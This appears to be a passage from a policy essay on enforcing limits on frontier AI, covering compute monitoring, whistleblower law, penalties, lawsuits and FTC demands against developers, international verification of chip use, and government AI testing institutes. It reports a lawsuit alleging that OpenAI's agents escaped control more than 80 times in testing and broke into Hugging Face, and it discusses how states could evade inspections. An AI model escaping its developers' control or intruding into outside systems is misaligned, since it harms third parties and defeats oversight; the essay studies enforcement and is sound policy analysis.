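Cloud providers already record how much computing power each customer rents, because they charge for it. To catch a customer who splits a job among several providers, they would have to report to one authority that could add up the totals. They would also need to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to do this for foreign customers and to report when those customers trained powerful models.

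Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. Suppose an owner declares 200,000 chips idle but is secretly using 29,000 of them. Each challenge has a 14.5% chance of reaching one of the busy chips, so the chance that 20 challenges find at least one is

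1 − 0.855<sup>20</sup> ≈ 96%.

This test costs little, but few owners leave such expensive chips idle. A more careful cheat would claim that the chips were answering customers' questions. Inspectors could check that claim against the site's network traffic, because thousands of chips training one model exchange data constantly, whereas chips serving customers mostly work in small groups. Belfield proposes that the authority halt any unauthorised run and penalise the developer and the data centre according to their degree of fault. A government could also bar a company that evaded oversight from buying large numbers of advanced chips.

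In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A judge can issue one under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the business has broken the law. An AI authority could use the same procedure for routine visits to large data centres.

### Whistleblowers

Staff can reveal things that meters can't detect, such as whether managers ignored a bad test result. Large projects are also hard to keep secret. If 50 employees know about an illegal run and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or about 78%. If legal protection doubled each person's chance to 6%, the total would rise to about 95%. But colleagues influence one another, so the true effect could be smaller in a company where everyone believes in the project.

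Employees can lose a lot by speaking out. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never enforced these terms, and it dropped them after journalists reported on them.

California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who only operates the chips must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. This is a significant gap, because an employee may discover a serious danger before anyone has broken a law.

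Rewards for informants could help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The same percentages would do little under SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation. An informant would get at most $300,000 per violation, which may be much less than a senior researcher's shares are worth.

### When a penalty deters

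A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule if

probability of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

A breach is punished only if the authority detects it, proves it, and collects the penalty. Suppose the authority detects 60% of breaches, proves 70% of those, and collects the penalty in 60% of the proven cases. The probability of punishment is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25%. If an early release would earn the developer $500 million, the penalty has to exceed about $2 billion to deter it. Doubling the probability to 50% would halve the necessary penalty to $1 billion.

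California's maximum fine would not deter a developer that expects to make $500 million by breaking the rule, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum, which is $300 million for a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion, would not deter it either. Taking away the profits is also not enough if the developer is caught only one time in four, because it would still gain $375 million on average.

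Raising penalties deters violations only up to a point. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests, despite the risk of enormous fines. A company that believes it is about to win the race to superintelligence might also disregard any fine.

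Penalties, like liability, can never match the worst possible harm. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits quote a warning from Anthropic's share-listing documents that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. To prevent harm on that scale, an authority has to be able to stop the activity beforehand.

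### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments and private groups are already trying to restrain AI developers with laws written for other purposes. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares.

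California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Release rules miss this conduct because the agents were running in internal tests. A public nuisance claim could reach it, but only if a court accepts that careless testing can itself be a public nuisance.

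The case also shows how much an authority depends on a developer for evidence. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, but complains that OpenAI answered its demands with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. The company says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to a statement reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

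A lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, with a judge to settle disputes. That evidence may be the suit's most valuable early result, whoever wins. If Bonta wins, the judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and punish it for disobeying.

The financial penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its company, as well as compensation for people who lost money. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a million misled users separately, the total would be $5 billion. Under this kind of law, a California appeals court in 2022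 upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

The case could take a long time. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000, and the suit was settled in 2019 for $305 million.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has sent Anthropic and OpenAI each 50 pages of demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October 2026 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

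The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a developer that exaggerates its safeguards even where no law requires them. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often through a settlement, and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

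Such orders can require a company to delete models as well as improve its advertising. In 2021 the photo company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had developed from users' photos after the FTC accused it of deceiving those users. The precedent is limited because Everalbum consented and the case concerned data rather than dangerous abilities. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

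The FTC's broad discretion lets it act without a new statute, but it also lets an administration choose which companies to pursue. Curi notes that Anthropic had warned investors of disproportionate government scrutiny. The earlier court ruling on retaliation against Anthropic makes this worry reasonable, though it does not show why the FTC opened its investigation. Publishing criteria for opening such cases would reduce the risk of selective enforcement.

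### Asking a judge to stop five companies

The nonprofits that quoted Anthropic's warning, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), which goes much further than requiring better testing. They rely on the same unfair competition law as Bonta and use the companies' own warnings as evidence, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly".

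Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it spends money to counter an unfair practice that threatens its existing mission.

If the plaintiffs won completely, they would get a halt to development that no legislature has approved. California courts can decline to issue such orders when doing so would require them to take over a regulator's work or settle complex economic policy, and the companies will probably argue that this case does both. A judge would also have to decide what counts as a new model and when development could resume. Even if the suit fails, it could produce evidence and put pressure on legislators. But it also gives company leaders a reason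 to talk less openly about danger, which would leave the public less informed.

Florida has asked for a narrower order, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 28 September 2026). A temporary injunction can take effect before a trial, so it is the fastest of these routes to a halt. The judge had not ruled by mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Eight other states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Each court could set a different standard, and a developer might have to satisfy all of them at once.

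### Would enforcement need intolerable surveillance?

Critics of strong control argue that better methods will eventually make dangerous capabilities cheap to develop, so a government will have to watch everyone to suppress them. In 2019, Bostrom explored an extreme case in which almost anyone could use a technology to cause mass destruction, and only constant monitoring of the whole population could prevent it. Such a system would be an ideal tool for a dictator. Even a milder version might let officials read the work of journalists, scientists or companies that compete with their friends' businesses.

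Supporters of compute-based rules reply that only the largest sites need watching. Belfield's usage reports would be anonymous, and his random challenges would not reveal what a chip was computing. A laptop could not contribute noticeably to a training run that needs 29,000 specialised chips. Governments already supervise other dangerous sites closely without watching everybody. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations inspectors permanently at commercial nuclear plants.

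The reply is convincing for the most advanced models, but it becomes less convincing over time for any fixed capability. If efficiency triples every year, a run that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in three years and about 120 in five, even if chips do not get faster. Thousands of organisations could own or rent 120 chips. To keep suppressing that capability, an authority would have to inspect universities and small businesses, or require cloud providers to examine what their customers do.

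A legislature can limit this expansion by setting a minimum site size in the statute and requiring a new vote to lower it. It can also forbid the authority to share its data with the police or intelligence agencies for other purposes. These limits would suit a restriction meant to last a few years while researchers improve safeguards and defenders repair vulnerable systems. They would not work for a permanent ban on a capability that keeps getting cheaper, so anyone proposing such a ban should say how much monitoring they would accept in ten years.

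## Can a restriction hold across borders?

A government's inspectors have no powers abroad. If one country restricts frontier AI, a country without those restrictions can still build the forbidden models, which may then do harm in the country that forbade them. All countries could agree to stop, but each might do best by breaking the agreement while the others kept it.

Rival states face much the same choice as the two companies that could each skip safety tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each get 5 if both halt and 2 if both continue. If only one halts, it gets 0 and the other gets 7. Neither can rely on the other's promise to halt unless it trusts the other or can check that it has halted. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) casts doubt on whether the United States and China have that trust.

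Verification can change the calculation. Suppose that a state resumes its own work as soon as it discovers a breach, which leaves both with 2. If the probability of discovery is *d*, cheating is worth

7(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 7 − 5*d*,

which is less than 5 when *d* is above 40%. Verification can therefore work without being perfect, but the discovery has to come before the cheat has finished building its model.

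### Ways to check what another country is doing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the available verification methods. It assumes that governments strongly want an agreement, but that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evasion. The table gives the paper's rough estimates of how long each method would take to prepare.

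| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Gaps between the chips a country reports and the chips that makers sold to it | Under a year | Leave out chips bought earlier or through intermediaries |
| Chip tracking | Chips that go missing between the factory and the data centre, or move later | Registers in under a year; remote location checks in two to four years | Smuggle chips, or make one device answer for another |
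| Inspections | Missing or altered chips at declared sites | Under a year for visits | Keep chips at a site it has not declared |
| National intelligence | Construction of large sites, unusual power use, secret projects | Satellite images available now | Use small sites that look like ordinary data centres |
| Devices on or beside chips | Forbidden training on known chips | One to three years to add to existing chips; two to five for new ones | Tamper with the device, or plant a flaw during manufacture |
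| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any breach, including secret sites | Under a year | Use a small, loyal team and intimidate its members |

The verification methods that are ready soonest require the most access. A country would declare where its AI chips are, and foreign inspectors would check a random sample and install cameras to make sure none were removed. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them.

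Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing. They could repeat a sample of the owner's declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. Nobody has built such a data centre, and each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the equipment. Another method is to divide chips into groups of about 128 and allow only slow connections between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code, although the limit would also block some harmless uses, such as generating video.

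Measuring power use is less intrusive but easier to fool, because a state could disguise training as ordinary use by running it somewhat more slowly. Inspectors could counter this by briefly looking at the code, recording the normal power pattern and investigating any later change. Because the inspectors would then know some of the country's most valuable secrets, Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their own government.

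A device fixed beside each chip might avoid much of this intrusion. Inside a sealed case, a secure processor would monitor the chip's work, and opening the case would destroy the chip. Both sides would have to trust the processor's design and its manufacturer.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining methods. They describe six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a breach, all six together would catch it with probability

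1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup> ≈ 88%.

Only the three layers that depend on people could be ready soon, and together they would reach 66%. The true figure may be lower, because a small team that keeps its secrets could defeat all three at once. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around the other three layers until researchers make substantial progress.

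### Slowing a secret training run a hundredfold

Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should aim to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Suppose that a model takes 100 days to train with all the chips it needs. A state that can hide only 1% of that number needs

100 days ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 days,

or about 27 years. A project that lasts so long is likely to be discovered, and its result would be obsolete if others had resumed development in the meantime.

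Better training methods considerably shorten the time a cheat needs. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, the cheat's best plan is to wait about three years, until its few chips can finish the job in 11 months, for a total of about four years. The table adds an invented 20% chance each year that somebody finds the hidden chips.

| Hidden chips, as a share of what the run needs | Time with today's methods | Time if efficiency triples yearly | Chance of discovery before the run ends |
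|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 years | 4 years | 59% |
| 10% | 2.7 years | 1.9 years | 35% |
| 100% | 100 days | 100 days | 6% |

In the earlier example, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed 40%. Hiding 1% of the chips would therefore not be worthwhile, but hiding 10% would be.

These are shares of the chips the run needs, not of the chips the country owns. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, so 1% is only 290 chips. If a country with a million chips hid 1% of them, it would have 10,000 hidden chips, enough to finish the run in 290 days. Inspectors who accounted for the other 99% would have slowed the run only about threefold.

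A state could also spread its hidden chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run on 100,000 chips, with 5,000 at each of 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a determined state could afford it. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for suspicious buildings.

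### MIRI's proposed treaty on superintelligence

A treaty that limited only chips would weaken every year, because better methods help a cheat so much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes restricting research as well. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of training and halted dangerous advances in capability until development could proceed safely. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. The agreement would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include work on training a model across many small sites.

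If these limits cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cheat with 1% of the chips would need more than eight years instead of four. Its chance of being caught would rise from 59% to about 85%.

But research is much harder to monitor than chips. A scientist can test an idea on a few processors or work it out on paper, and a ban on publishing such work would raise the same free-speech problems that restrictions on model weights already do. Inspectors might end up watching individual researchers, and many people who accept monitoring of data centres would reject that.

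AI progress could also undermine the checks. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may not reach an agreement until AI systems can do expert work. A state that now needs 1,000 skilled people for a major attack on a data centre's security might then be able to use the equivalent of 100,000. AI could strengthen the defence too, but devices already built into chips would be slow to replace.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. For now, their proposal is more useful as a list of what governments would have to prepare if they changed their minds.

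### An agency, a treaty or an alliance

Belfield considers three international institutions, two of them modelled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would grow out of the existing network of AI security institutes, set safeguards, monitor whether national regulators followed them, and eventually try inspecting data centres.

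A Secure Chips Agreement would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Only countries that met the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join. Ho and colleagues left open how to give countries such a reason to join their own proposed governance organisation.

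The third institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at secure sites. It needs the fewest countries to agree at the start, because rivals would join only later. But because it would initially exclude China, it could not reassure China and might make China race harder. The wartime atomic project also gives allies reason for caution. Britain contributed scientists and research, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut it off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain built its own bomb.

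Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also discouraged governments from building one.

The NPT has also failed to stop some countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. Iraq joined the treaty and let inspectors visit its declared sites while it secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at a site they visited. The extent of the programme emerged only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments then drafted a protocol that gave inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places. Detection alone did not stop North Korea. Inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium in 1992, but it left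 the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

States have also tended to agree to restrictions they could check. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from afar. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it.

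AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, because fewer companies make the essential equipment, but it is harder in others. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for a bomb, and physics keeps that figure roughly constant, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Training an AI model leaves no trace like the particles from uranium enrichment, which inspectors can collect with a cloth, and a spy can carry the finished model away on a disk. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power, but the same AI model that helps a company write software may also be able to attack a power grid.

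The NPT also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that let today's leading countries continue development while others stopped would be at least as unequal, and it would not protect anyone from an accident in one of those leading countries.

Ho and colleagues think adequate monitoring between rival great powers would be very difficult, though these powers may share an interest in safety. They also point to bodies with less intrusive methods, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It isn't based on a treaty, but banks are wary of countries on its public lists. A similar list of countries with poor AI oversight might influence where companies build data centres, although it would do little to stop a superpower.

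### Chip smuggling and export controls

Export controls are the nearest thing to an international restriction on frontier AI already in force, and they test whether governments can keep track of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all the chips were as powerful as an H100, 10,000 would be enough for the 290-day run described above, and 140,000 could finish it in about three weeks. The wide range is also a problem for inspectors, who cannot account for all the chips without knowing how many there are.

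The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls, had a budget of about $191 million in 2024 for all controlled products. Nvidia's revenue in the following financial year was about $130 billion, nearly 700 times as much. The bureau reportedly had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which smugglers have sent chips. More money alone would not solve this, because inspecting a warehouse today does not show where its chips will be next month. A register of serial numbers and remote location checks would help a small staff track more chips.

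Governments also have conflicting aims for chip exports. Belfield's treaty would reserve advanced chips for countries that accept safeguards. But after meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026, President Trump said that they had discussed both AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). A government that trades chips for other concessions has less to offer in return for inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could verify how customers used their chips, governments could replace some bans on whole countries with limits on particular uses, and companies could sell more.

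### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risk. Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda in May, arguing that people could misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm wherever it was built. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one refers to AI as "Super Intelligence". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement had few details.

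In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a weapon whether a person will make the decision in a war.

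*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the dialogue modest. Officials and technical experts would exchange good practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without negotiating a deal like an arms-control treaty or discussing export controls. A 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. The modest approach has a better chance of producing something soon, and an incident channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But exchanging good practice gives neither side a way to check whether the other has stopped anything.

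### New organisations and compacts

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be headquartered there. The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela. Fudan University (2026) reported that seven more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed on 31 July.

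*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works by extensive consultation. The body could give countries without their own frontier developers a place to discuss standards and get help with AI. To verify a halt, it would also need inspectors, and the United States would have to let them in.

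The UN has a broader membership. The resolution that created its scientific panel in 2025 also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can use the Dialogue to compare policies, but it covers only non-military AI and cannot bind anyone. In September 2025 a senior White House official told the UN that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

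Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when it holds the presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
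- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute says there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems.

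Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to join the compact. They may find it easy to accept because it sets no limit on training or capability. Its guardrail on independent experts comes closest to verification, but a government could satisfy it by choosing the experts itself, and a rival would have no reason to believe them. Common standards and incident reports would still help prepare for a stricter agreement, since states must define a rule in the same way before they can verify compliance with it.

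### Would stopping alone only hand over the lead?

Many opponents of a domestic halt say that developers in other countries would build dangerous AI anyway. Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and stop for a year. If the Chinese developers keep up their pace, they will be four months ahead when the halt ends. The country that had worried most about safety would then have less influence over the same systems. Baker and colleagues note that legislators in both countries have backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind.

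The same example also shows that a leader can delay for a time without losing its lead, since American developers would still be two months ahead after a six-month halt. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China "substantially behind" in May, according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). Scher and Thiergart accept that if the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls and very good security for its models, it may not need an agreement for a time and could slow frontier development with domestic law alone. The estimates of smuggling suggest that the condition on export controls is only partly met, and any delay would use up part of the lead.

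The followers' progress may also depend on the leader's. Developers who are behind can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's answers or steal its weights. If the leader stops, they have less to copy, so each month of the halt may close the gap by less than a month. How much they would slow down is unknown, and the effect would matter less as they caught up.

A country can also make its halt conditional. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The partial test ban followed in 1963. An informal pause can begin quickly and give diplomats time, but a state can end it whenever it is ready. A conditional halt on AI would be riskier because other countries might not notice a training run, whereas they noticed nuclear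 explosions at once.

Finally, the argument about the lead assumes that the winner benefits. Return to the two rival states and suppose that their leaders come to think that a system built in a race might escape its own makers' control. The value of continuing alone then falls from 7 to, say, 4, which is less than the 5 that each gets if both halt. A state no longer wants to cheat on a rival that keeps its word, but it still does better to continue if the rival continues. If it thinks the rival will halt with probability *q*, halting is the better choice when

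5*q* > 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so *q* > 2/3.

Each state then needs reassurance more than a threat of punishment, and even imperfect inspections could provide that reassurance. But if either government still values winning at 7, it will cheat whenever it expects to escape detection. Whether a proposed halt would hold therefore depends on what both countries' leaders believe about the danger, as well as on how many chips inspectors can find.

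## Who would do the work, and how fast can capacity be built?

Some institution has to employ the inspectors who check training runs, at home or abroad. Few governments have staff with the necessary skills, and Britain's AISI, one of the best-funded teams, has no legal power over developers.

### The bodies that exist

| Body | Money | Staff | Access to models | Position in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
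| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year | No permanent head | By agreement with developers | Part of the Commerce Department, with growing White House control |
| AISI (Britain) | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | By agreement with developers | Part of the science and technology department |
| AI Office (European Union) | From the European Commission's budget | About 140, of whom about 40 work on AI safety | Can demand it by law since August 2026 | Part of the Commission |
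| Planned German institute | Proposals of €60 million to €75 million a year or more | Borrowed from two existing agencies | By agreement with developers | Undecided |
| Cyberspace Administration and research institutes (China) | No comparable public figure | No comparable public figure | Companies must submit public services for assessment | State regulator, with separate research institutes |

CAISSI is closest to the leading developers but has little money. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of free model access, equal to 4% of CAISSI's yearly budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since.

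CAISI's staff were also recently told to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials there. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more attention and money.

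An institute can be close to the head of government and still test honestly. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the British prime minister, yet the institute publishes results that embarrass developers. A better sign of independence is whether testers can publish findings their own government dislikes. CAISSI currently publishes no findings.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of about $88 million and priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But developers do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their best models, and AISI cannot order developers to fix anything.

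The EU's AI Office has those powers but is short of people. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units most involved and expects about 40 more posts in 2027. That would bring them to 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

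Germany promised in 2024 to support institutes of this kind, but its National Security Council did not decide to create one until June 2026. A small team drawn from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency had started work by August. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that this arrangement could discourage developers from sharing secrets, because the Network Agency also helps enforce the AI Act and could use what it learned to ask the Commission to act against them. LawAI therefore wants the testers clearly separated from the regulators. This separation makes sense while developers grant access voluntarily, but it matters less where testers have a legal right to demand access.

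China separates power from expertise in another way. The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees the assessment and registration of public AI services, mostly checks content. Most experts on catastrophic risks work at research institutes, several of which formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association mainly represents China in international discussions and has no power over developers. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also builds large models, so its evaluations of them would not be fully independent.

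### What Britain lost in September

On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and justified the policy by saying "because they're American companies".

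Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. In April, AISI had been the only government organisation outside the United States to test the original Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

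The administration soon changed its mind. Developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to an 11 October report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The American request had a reasonable purpose. A model that finds unknown flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them, and each extra copy is another target for thieves. But making British testers wait could leave more weaknesses undetected. If American and British testers each had an independent 60% chance of finding a given weakness, one team alone would miss it 40% of the time, while both would miss it only 16% of the time. The American review can last up to 30 days, and SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a British team that had to wait for the review to end might have no time to test a model before release.

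AISI lost access through no failing in its work, and neither money nor skill could have prevented it. Any country without frontier developers depends for access on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. Even the EU's legal powers might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because they apply only to models on the European market. Countries could bargain together. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports a plan led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. But such a body would need an agreement with Washington before it could rely on access to American models.

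CAISI's access also depends on agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that these include agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI is in a stronger position than AISI because the US government can back a request with export controls.

### Pay, clearance and the revolving door

AISI's staff, other than senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". LawAI cites an industry survey in which pay for AI safety specialists had risen 45% since 2023. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's job had closed.

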